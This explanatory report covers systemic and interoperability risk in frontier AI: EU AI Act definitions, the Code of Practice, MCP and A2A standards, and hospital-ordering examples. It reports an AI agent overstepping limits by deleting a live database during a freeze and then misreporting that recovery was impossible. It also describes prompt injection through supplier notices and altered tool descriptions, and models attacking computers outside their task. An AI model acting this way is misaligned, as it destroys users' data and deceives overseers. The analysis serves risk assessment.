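# Systemic impact and interoperability risk in frontier AI risk assessment

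## The terms, and how a frontier model reaches society

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, from drafting letters to writing software, and other organisations can build it into many different products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Developers have mostly assessed frontier models by testing what they can do, for example whether a model can find weaknesses in software or help a novice make a weapon. These tests examine the model more or less alone, so they reveal little about its systemic impact, meaning its effects on institutions, markets or society once very many people use it. They also reveal little about what goes wrong when the model exchanges data or actions with other software, organisations or AI systems. "Interoperability risk" is a descriptive label for that problem, not an established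 term.

### Models, systems and agents

People rarely deal with a model directly. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). An AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

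The distinction between a model and the application built on it has already mattered in law. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the output. In Italy in 2023, by contrast, the concern was with the model. The data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but these changed the service and may not have affected any personal data the model had already absorbed.

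An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually through tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. An integration is a connection through which the model exchanges data or actions with something else. An affordance is anything the setting lets a model do. The same model has very different affordances in a chat window and in a purchasing department, so testing the model alone can miss much of what it can do in a particular setting.

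### From the developer to the affected person

A frontier model reaches the public through a chain of organisations. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists the usual links: firms that supply training data, the developer of the model, hosting services such as Amazon Bedrock or Hugging Face that make models available, the organisations that build on them, and the end users. A downstream provider is an organisation that builds a product or service on another organisation's model. The deployer is the organisation that puts that product or service into use.

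*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces what information passes along the chain under the EU AI Act when a bank builds hiring software on someone else's model. The model's developer publishes a summary and gives the bank technical documentation; anything further depends on a contract between them. The bank gives the finished application and instructions for use to a human resources department, which runs and oversees the software and sees its output. Applicants learn the decision and AI's role in it, and can ask for an explanation of the decision's main elements.

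Each party in this chain has only part of the information. The developer knows what data went into training, what safety problems arose and how the model did in internal tests, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this stays undisclosed. But the developer may have only a rough idea of how hiring software uses the model, or may not know that the software exists. The bank knows the instructions, filters and databases it has added, but it cannot probe the model as it could one of its own. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows how this weakens the bank's explanations: a downstream firm has to base its explanation of a prediction on explanations from other firms, and errors can accumulate along the way. The human resources department sees real applicants and outputs but little of what lies behind them, and the rejected applicant has even less information. *Regulating AI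 Agents* (2026) finds that model providers generally have more technical expertise, while system providers and deployers better understand the setting in which the model is used.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that nobody sees the whole system, because each party can typically see and control only the components it manages. They argue that releasing a model's parameters for anyone to download helps less than one might expect, because the software around the model can remain closed. Agents make the problem harder because they may choose their tools while they work, so the chain can differ from one task to the next.

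In a hypothetical example, fifty hospitals order the same medicine through AI agents built on the same frontier model. Each hospital needs 20 units a week, and total supply is 1,000 units a week, exactly enough for all fifty. Each agent reads its own hospital's stock records, checks what the wholesaler has available and places an order. Each hospital sees only its own order, and patients see only whether the medicine is available. The wholesaler sees all fifty orders but doesn't know that the same model is behind them. The model's developer may see the agents' requests but have no reason to connect them with a single, limited stock.

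### Two risks that can occur separately

Systemic impact is an effect on institutions, markets or society that is not visible in any one user's exchange with the model. It depends heavily on reach, the number of people and organisations that use the model or are affected by it. Systemic impact need not be harmful, but risk assessment focuses on harmful cases.

Student use of chatbots is a case of systemic impact without integration. The chatbot has no connection to the school's records or any other software, so students copy the text across themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that widespread use by students poses significant challenges to the integrity and validity of existing academic assessments. One student getting help with an essay may look harmless, but when most of a year group does the same, universities and employers can no longer learn much from a mark about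 what a student can do.

Interoperability risk arises from a model's connections, not from the model alone. Neumann and Singh illustrate this with an invented scenario in which the harm stays small. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service then classifies the case as a crisis and returns an intervention plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to match. A remark about a stressful day ends up as a high-priority case with a formal report on file. Each component has done roughly what its makers intended, and society at large is unaffected. The scenario is evidence that such a chain is possible, but not of how often one occurs.

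In the hospital example both risks are present, and failures could spread in two ways that call for different remedies. A cascade is a failure in one part of a connected system that causes failures in others. If the wholesaler's stock service went down and the agents responded by flooding a second supplier with orders until its service failed too, that would be a cascade. Correlated failures tend to happen together because they share a cause. If all fifty agents misread the same stock notice in the same way, because the same model reads it for each of them, nothing has passed from one hospital to another, and cutting the links between hospitals would not help. (Neumann and Singh use "cascade" more broadly, for the way components' effects build on one another whether or not anything has failed.)

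Government technical bodies had raised both concerns in writing by late 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), dated 20 November, lists six aspects of a good assessment. It includes "interaction with other deployed systems" among the things to monitor after release and, under a different heading, calls on assessors to consider the downstream impacts of adoption at scale. The two-page statement gives no method for either and leaves members free to assess risk in their own way. The group has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

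### The steps of risk assessment

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations manage risk, following ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. Organisations first plan the assessment, setting its scope and the criteria for an acceptable risk. In the hospital example, a criterion might be that no ordering error may leave a ward without the medicine for more than a day.

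Identification means finding and describing what could go wrong. Assessors look for risk sources, which are factors that can create a risk alone or in combination, and then for the events and consequences that might follow. Some risk sources, such as high voltage, are dangerous in themselves, but many are not, such as poor data or confusion over who has authority to decide. For the hospitals, a list might include the shared model, an ambiguous stock notice and the lack of a limit on order size.

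Risk analysis estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, using tests, records of use, reports of past incidents and expert judgement. Risk evaluation then compares that estimate with the criteria from the planning stage to determine whether the risk is acceptable. The term can be confusing because AI developers also use "model evaluations" to mean tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Those tests are part of risk analysis, and running them does not complete a risk evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such tests do not directly measure the risk a model poses.

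If the risk is too high, the next step is mitigation, which means adding measures that make the harm less likely or less severe, such as a cap on each hospital's weekly order. The assessors then repeat the steps with these measures in place until the remaining risk meets the criteria.

Many frontier developers judge a narrower measure, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. The choice of baseline can determine the result. If rival models would misread the stock notice just as often, the hospitals' model adds almost no risk compared with them, but it may add a great deal compared with fifty purchasing clerks who make different mistakes in different weeks.

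The steps assume that the system under assessment has a clear boundary, which is hard to draw for a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list a system's dependencies or to decide who is responsible for the interfaces between them, and they conclude that this creates blind spots at integration points. Developers also often assess a model early, while many harms appear only after other firms have built it into applications and deployed them widely. Post-market monitoring, the collection of evidence about a model's use and effects after its release, is meant to catch these later harms, but data on where and how organisations have integrated models remain limited.

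### Words with more than one meaning

"Interoperability" is usually a favourable term in AI policy. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* uses the phrase "interoperable principles and best practices" for rules that different countries can apply side by side. According to the network's joint statement, reproducible assessments should also make methods more interoperable, so that one institute can build on another's results. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "interoperability challenges", it means incompatible national standards. In all these uses, the problem is a lack of compatibility. Interoperability risk instead concerns technical connections, including those that work exactly as designed, so it can remain even when rules are fully harmonised.

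"Systemic risk" is a more troublesome term because three communities each use it differently. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, trace it to finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. The classic route is contagion, in which a bank fails and cannot repay its creditors, causing some of them to fail too.

Writers on AI often call a risk systemic if it could cause broad harm to society, however that harm arises. Darius and colleagues adopt a definition that covers serious damage to social values, assets or goods, whether sudden, such as a blackout caused by an error in an AI-run power grid, or gradual, such as growing polarisation on social media. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to risks that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly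 from AI capabilities". Its examples include job losses and weakened critical thinking.

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and to harm that can spread at scale. The choice of definition changes which risks an assessor examines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon under malicious use, outside its category of systemic risks, but the EU definition can include it. The three meanings also apply differently to the hospitals. A shortage that spreads from one supplier to the next resembles systemic risk in the financial sense. A gradual loss of purchasing skill among hospital staff fits the broad social sense, though it involves no contagion. Either could do real damage without meeting the legal definition.

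## Which effects on society count as systemic risks

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Under the Act, a provider is whoever puts a model on the market, usually its developer. The legal definition of systemic risk determines which effects on society providers have to examine, and lawyers disagree about what it covers. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new commentary on the rules, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

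### The three conditions in Article 3(65)

Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the firms between the developer and the finished product.

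The word "specific" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to read the requirement that a risk be specific to these capabilities. If the whole category of risk has to be new with the most advanced models, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the risk only has to come from an ability that the most advanced models happen to have, such as writing text, then bias and false answers qualify easily. Hacker and colleagues think the law supports a reading between these two, in which a risk qualifies if its level is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.

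This reading can exclude a large harm and include a small one. Suppose older models cause 1,000 serious cases of one harm a year and the newest models would cause 1,050. For a second harm, the figures are 1 and 20. The second harm is probably "specific" to the newest models and the first probably isn't, although the first is more than fifty times as large.

The meaning of "most advanced" also changes as models improve. In a September 2025 draft of the same paper, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards considered a reading in which the phrase covers only the current top models in a public ranking, such as the top five. GPT-4o could then lose its status within months, even if its users and dangers stayed the same, just as its developer turned its attention to newer models. They preferred a fixed reference point, such as the best models of August 2024, but noted that the Commission's guidelines reject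 a fixed level.

The requirement of an "impact on the Union market" can be read narrowly or broadly. Read narrowly, it means economic damage, which would exclude an insult to human dignity or a distorted election unless someone could show a commercial effect. Hacker and colleagues argue for a broader reading, in which the EU market is created by law and fundamental rights are part of its structure. This reading makes the condition easier to meet, but they admit that the wording doesn't settle the point.

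The examples of systemic risks in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes or economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. (Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties of their own.) According to the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and depends on factors such as its autonomy and access to tools. The recital also mentions a chain reaction, similar to a cascade, that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community.

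Suppose the fifty hospitals run short of their medicine because every ordering agent misreads the same stock notice. This would clearly harm public health, but the impact on the EU market is less clear if all the hospitals are in one region. It is also doubtful that the risk is specific to highly capable models, because a weaker model would probably misread the notice more often. One could answer that no hospital would have let a weaker model place orders. Article 3(65) leaves open whether the trust people place in a capable model counts as part of the risk.

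Article 51 separately determines which models bring their providers under these duties. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent. Both routes remain in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The wording suggests that capability alone is enough, but Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also pose a risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65). Otherwise, they argue, a top model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky.

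### Appendix 1 of the Code of Practice

Providers that have to apply this definition can use the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and the Commission endorsed. Its safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to the "small number" of providers whose models carry systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only that chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the chapter, and its Appendix 1 turns the definition into lists.

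The appendix starts from five types of risk, which are the five kinds of harm in Article 3(65): to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include accidents, damage to infrastructure and the concentration of power, as well as risks to privacy, public mental health, economic security, the environment and animal welfare.

Three characteristics are essential. They are the conditions of Article 3(65), repeated without further explanation. Six others strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic: it grows with a model's capabilities, it grows with the model's reach, it can happen faster than anyone can respond, it can set off other risks, its effects are hard to undo, and a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm. The hospital shortage has several of these features. A slow loss of purchasing skill among hospital staff has fewer,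 though it might be harder to reverse.

The appendix then lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, and says that the list is not exhaustive. Many concern reach or connections.

| Group of sources | Number listed | Entries that bear on reach or connections |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (what the model can do) | 14 | Working autonomously; using tools, including a computer; controlling physical systems |
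| Propensities (what it tends to do) | 10 | Bias; false answers; unreliable performance; colluding with other AI; mis-coordination or conflict with other AI |
| Affordances and context | 13 | Access to tools, other AI and critical infrastructure; numbers of business users and end users; level of human oversight; interaction with other AI |

Interoperability risk appears in all three groups, but only as a source of risk. A provider that finds its model colluding with another company's model still has to show what large-scale harm could follow. The chapter's introductory recitals support this reading, stating that the chapter covers models and not AI systems, but that an assessment should include other software into which the model may foreseeably be integrated.

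Providers must always assess four risks. The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier for novices to build. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, where a model helps with large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

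*Regulating AI Agents* calls these four a mandatory floor. For all other risks, the provider compiles its own list from the five types and decides which entries are systemic. Discrimination appears among the examples and the propensities but not among these four, so how seriously a provider treats it depends largely on that provider's judgement.

### Wider lists from researchers

Researchers have mostly drawn the boundary more broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of such risk, drawn from 86 papers. The team searched three academic databases and began with 1,781 documents. Three reviewers independently screened titles and abstracts to select the 86.

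Eleven of the 13 categories have a rough counterpart in the Code. Control, security and warfare overlap with the four mandatory risks. Discrimination, democracy, information, fundamental rights, economy, environment, power and harms to non-humans resemble the Code's wider examples. The other two are failures of governance, which the Code doesn't list as a risk, and irreversible social change, which it treats as a characteristic that other risks may have. The sources of risk differ more. The Code's are mainly properties of a model and its setting, whereas Uuk and colleagues also include unclear responsibility, small effects that accumulate, and the difficulty of noticing some harms.

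The taxonomy records the risks scholars had discussed by 2024 and does not assess whether any of them is plausible. This first version, described as a rapid review, includes work that had not been peer reviewed. It adopts the wording of Article 3(65) but in practice treats it as covering any large-scale threat to society. The search terms included "artificial intelligence" in general, and the review did not test whether a risk was specific to the most advanced models.

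Newer schemes sort risks by how the harm comes about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that a risk can belong to more than one group. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) presents the 13 categories alongside the AI Risk Repository, which classifies each risk by subject and by cause: whether a person or an AI system caused it, whether on purpose, and when.

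Hacker and colleagues sort failures by the level at which they occur: in one widely adopted model, in several models that fail together, in a model built into a large online platform, or in a model built into an institution such as a police force or a bank. This is more useful than a list of topics for finding interoperability risk because it directs an assessor to the points where a model connects to other systems or institutions. To decide whether a harm is systemic, they consider its scale, whether it is collective, whether it can be reversed, and how unpredictably it spreads, but not how advanced the model is.

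### A proposal to measure reach

Recital 110 and the Code both treat reach as increasing risk, but neither explains how to count it. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, asked outside experts for a method. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model. They consider access through chat windows and through programming interfaces, which let other software call the model. Under their method, providers above certain thresholds would report monthly user numbers to the authority that enforces the Act. The views in the study are their own, not the Commission's.

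Some researchers focus on harms that appear only when many people use the same model. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it may sway a few users slightly. With a hundred million users, these small shifts can add up to a change in public debate. Cultural bias, stereotypes and misleading answers about climate change could add up in the same way. These harms do not require an especially capable model or any misuse.

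Röttger and colleagues judge these harms likely to be less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, because reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they consider it almost certain that these harms are already happening, while experts disagree about how probable the catastrophic ones are. They also find some legal support in Recital 111 of the Act, which mentions significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission considers when it designates a model, presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

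Counting direct users works well for chatbots but poorly for integrations. The fifty hospitals count as fifty business users with a few purchasing staff each, far below any sensible threshold, even though every patient who needs the medicine depends on them. The study deliberately excludes models in critical settings such as healthcare, finance and infrastructure, where the place of use matters more than the number of users.

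### Four hard cases

**Discrimination at scale.** A biased model can treat a group unfairly in millions of exchanges, but it's unclear whether the risk is greater in more advanced models. In the studies that Hacker and colleagues review, further training on human or AI feedback reduced some open bias in larger models, while implicit bias increased with size in the Llama and GPT families. They conclude that discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. They also find that discrimination harms markets, since biased hiring puts the wrong people in jobs and biased lending denies capital to sound borrowers.

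The argument from wide use is open to challenge, because an older model with as many users would pose the same danger. Without that argument, the case that the risk is specific to frontier models rests on mixed evidence about bias in models that developers have since replaced.

**Widespread false answers** fit the definition of systemic risk poorly, because the risk per answer isn't specific to the best models. Newer models tend to make fewer such errors. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that measured rates of false output of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now long out of date. False answers might still qualify on the grounds that advanced models make their errors more convincing, with polished prose and apparently sound references, so people act on them more often. Hacker and colleagues call this a "narrow road" to recognition. They also distinguish scale from severity. ChatGPT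 once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children, which harmed him gravely but isn't a systemic risk if such cases stay exceptional.

Large-scale unemployment would affect the market, and it could spread through every product built on a model. It may also meet the specificity condition more easily than false answers do, because a more capable model can take over more kinds of work. Recital 110 and the Code both mention economic security. But job losses are hard to attribute to a particular model. Röttger and colleagues exclude labour markets from their study because the disruption comes from the wide use of AI in general, whereas the Act regulates particular models. Each provider could truthfully say that most of the losses would have happened without its model. Job losses can therefore fit the definition of systemic risk and still be left out of a provider's assessment, even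 where researchers can measure effects on work.

The biases of a weak model with a vast number of users may influence as many people as those of any frontier model, but they aren't specific to frontier capabilities. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues think the law supports, they are not systemic risks. Yet Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk because of its "impact", and reach is among the criteria. An explanatory text from the Commission also describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from others with "an equivalent impact". If the Commission designated a model for its reach, the provider would have to assess systemic risks under a definition that seems to exclude the harm that led to the designation. Unless the definition is read more broadly, the power to designate models for their reach has little purpose.

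### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risk". It governs online platforms and search engines and places its heaviest duties on the largest of them. Hacker and colleagues compare it with the AI Act and find that the Digital Services Act handles systemic risk better.

| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | General-purpose AI models | Online platforms and search engines |
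| Main trigger for systemic-risk duties | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations of training | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU |
| Meaning of systemic risk | A definition with three conditions | No definition; a list of four categories |
| Typical route of harm | From a model into the products built on it | From user to user |
| Must the risk affect the EU market? | Yes | No |

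The four categories are illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to public health, minors and well-being, including gender-based violence. The law explicitly mentions discrimination. False answers on a service large enough for the law to cover can qualify if they concern an election or damage someone's reputation. The effects of a weak model with a vast audience can also qualify, because the service's duties don't depend on how advanced its technology is. Job losses don't clearly fit any of the four categories.

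On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks.

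It is still unsettled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users, who are only part of its audience, and that many conversations involve no web search. They see a case for including ordinary chat, since the law requires a company to assess its service's "related systems", but they don't consider the question settled. The designation more clearly benefits researchers, who will be able to request data on systemic risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

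The designation applies to a service, so it doesn't cover the same model inside a bank's hiring software or a hospital's ordering agent. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, when a designated platform or search engine contains a model, the corresponding AI Act duties are presumed to be met unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this presumption can work only if the company assesses the model and the platform together. A search engine company, for instance, would have to examine how the engine's prominence exposes millions of people to a model's occasional errors.

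### How wide the definition should be

Hacker and colleagues object that Article 3(65) merges the question of what endangers society with the question of which companies should have heavy duties. Their counterexamples include image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures, and ageing AI in banks that fails repeatedly. They would remove both the link to frontier capabilities and the market condition, and separately set any thresholds for which providers have duties.

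Much of the case for a narrow scope comes from the same authors. They accept that lawmakers may limit the duties to spare small companies, draw a clear line for everyone, or concentrate enforcement where the danger is greatest. They also warn in their September 2025 draft that if leaking personal data or making false statements about people were enough on its own, nearly every general-purpose model would count as systemically risky, and the category would no longer distinguish some models from others.

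Two further points favour the narrow approach. First, a model's developer can test whether the model helps to build a weapon, but it can't see which applicants a bank's hiring software turns away. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which place duties on those closer to the decision. Second, a long, open list has drawbacks. Critics of the Digital Services Act, cited by Hacker and colleagues, complain that leaving systemic risk undefined invites political pressure and bargaining by the platforms. A regulator with limited staff may also be more effective if it examines four dangers closely than if it can only ask about thirteen.

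These are good reasons to keep the number of regulated companies small, but weaker reasons for excusing a covered company from examining discrimination or false answers, since that would add work for existing providers without bringing in new ones. The narrow wording of Article 3(65) also provides little clarity. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". The clear line in the present system comes from the computation threshold in Article 51, which could remain if Article 3(65) were broadened.

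The largest gap is for weak but popular models that run outside any designated platform and outside the high-risk uses. Unless the Commission designates such a model, its provider has only the general documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models. Designating individual models, based on the monthly user reports that Röttger and colleagues propose, would close much of that gap without designating every small developer's model. For this to work, Article 3(65) would have to cover harms that come from reach alone.

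## How connecting a model to other software creates risk

Appendix 1 of the Code of Practice lists access to tools and to other AI systems as sources of systemic risk, but it doesn't explain how a connection makes a model more dangerous. In a chat window, a model's error is text that does harm only if a person acts on it. A connected model's error can itself be an action, such as placing an order, making a payment or deleting a file. An error rate of one in 200 may be tolerable in a chat window but unacceptable in a purchasing department. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) locates risk in tool use and organisational processes as well as in individual outputs. Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse to be immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on the tools and software around them.

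### How an error becomes a harmful act

The most direct risk comes from giving a model more permissions than it needs. Suppose a hospital's agent needs only to read the stock records and order up to 20 units a week. To save time, the hospital gives it the purchasing department's login, which also lets it order any amount, cancel orders and change suppliers. The model then misreads 20 as 200, and the wholesaler ships 200 units out of a total supply of 1,000. That leaves 180 fewer units for other hospitals, which is the full amount that nine of them needed. If the agent's permission had been limited to 20 units a week, the wholesaler's system would have rejected the order.

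Mismatched assumptions can produce the same shortage without any misreading. If the hospital's records count single vials and the wholesaler's system counts boxes of ten, the agent orders 20 vials by sending "20" and the wholesaler ships 20 boxes. Each program passes its own tests because each handles the number correctly in its own units.

Untrusted content is risky because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can write text that an agent will read can try to give it instructions, which is called prompt injection. For example, a supplier could send a notice telling all purchasing software to double its next order. A clerk would probably call to ask why, but an agent might comply. The guide *MCP Security Best Practices* recommends treating everything a tool returns as untrusted. It also warns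 that a tool's description can change after someone has reviewed it. Because the model reads the description too, such a change can redirect it.

An error can also pass down a chain of programs. For example, an agent wrongly records that a ward has closed, so a forecasting program lowers the expected demand and an ordering program cancels the standing order. The later programs don't catch the error because they check only the format of their input, not whether it is true. Staff who compare the three systems will find no discrepancy, since all three now reflect the same error.

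A product can change even when the company selling it has altered nothing, because the model's developer may replace the model behind the same interface. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes training two versions of its model Claude Mythos 5. The second version's training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions and left out some exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. Staff found this version much more usable and safety tests showed only a small decline, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably made the model less safe. Chat users may welcome fewer clarifying questions, but when a model places orders, a question may be the last chance to catch a mistake before the order goes through.

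Finally, many safeguards are outside the model, such as standing instructions, filters on requests, a second model that reviews actions, and a screen that asks for confirmation. A hospital that uses the model through a programming interface may have only some of these, so the developer may have tested a different system from the one the hospital uses. These safeguards can have a very large effect on how a model behaves. OpenAI's 2026 technical report on an intrusion into the hosting service Hugging Face gives preliminary results from a test of how often a model attacked computers outside its task. With the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the sparse instructions used for research.

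### What the connection standards settle

Without a common standard, developers need a separate connection for each pairing of an AI application and a tool. Ten applications and twenty tools could require 200 connections. If everyone follows one standard, each application and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 30 implementations.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the usual standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Each tool is connected through a program called a server, which lists the tool's functions with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The model picks a function, the application sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result for the model to read. A wholesaler's server might offer two functions, "check stock" and "place order".

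Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents can read the card and hand over a task without a person arranging it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. For example, a hospital's agent could ask a wholesaler's agent to find a substitute for a missing medicine. The two agents don't share their memory, reasoning or private instructions, which the developer's guide *A2A Protocol v1.0* calls "opaque execution". This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents the hospital's agent from seeing why the wholesaler's agent chose a particular substitute. The Linux Foundation describes MCP and A2A as complementary, with MCP for an organisation's internal tools and data and A2A for coordination between organisations.

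Both standards changed in 2026. The first stable version of A2A came out on 12 March, and the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation in August, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*. The current version of MCP came out on 28 July. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls it the largest revision since the launch. The revision tightens the rules for proving who may use a server and guarantees at least twelve months' formal notice before a feature is removed. That guarantee covers only the protocol's own features and doesn't require anyone to give notice of a new model or a change in what a tool does.

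The July version also removed sessions, which let a server keep track of a user's earlier requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that a server that needs to remember earlier requests now issues a label, which the application sends back with each later request. This makes large services easier to run but leaves more for the integrator to get right. If a hospital's agent sends back the label of another hospital's order, only the server's own checks will prevent it from changing that order. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) gives a similar example in which developers have to limit each access token, the digital pass that the agent presents, so that one user's agent can't access another user's shopping cart.

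| Matter | What the standards provide | What the integrator still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a tool or agent | Lists of functions; agent cards | Whether the description is accurate and hasn't changed since review |
| Making a request | A common message format | Whether the content makes sense, including units and quantities |
| Access | Rules for proving identity and permission | How much each agent may do |
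| Consent | Principles for applications to follow | What users see, and when they have to approve an action |
| Long tasks | A way to check progress and collect the result later | Limits on cost and on the number of tasks |

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires that users understand and explicitly agree to all access to their data and all operations. But the protocol cannot enforce this, as TechInformed notes, so the protection depends on whoever builds the application and the server.

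Official guidance has mostly warned about this gap. On 20 May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) released *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide to designing secure MCP systems. The guide outlines gaps that organisations must close to use MCP safely in security-critical settings, and refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance from April. According to TechInformed, the NSA attributes much of the risk to how people implement the protocol, and its concerns include weak access controls, poor approval procedures and limited activity records. The law firm Reed Smith summarises the agency's message as a warning that adoption has outpaced safeguards.

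Some integrators neglect basic security. Forkast reports that the security company Trend Micro found 492 MCP servers that anyone on the network could reach without authentication or encryption. These servers exposed 1,402 tools. Without the total number of servers, the count doesn't show how common the problem is. New features can also create more security work. SecurityWeek reports a concern that a single request that takes little compute to send could start a long, compute-heavy task on someone else's server.

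### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

#### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to his company, SaaStr, had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin restored it manually.

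The agent ignored a clear instruction, ran a destructive command and gave false information about recovery. Its later explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can give a plausible account of its own conduct even when the account is false. The command could destroy live data because the agent had direct access to the live database. Lemkin's team had assumed that the test version of the application used a separate one. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive also said that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation, which may explain its wrong answer about recovery.

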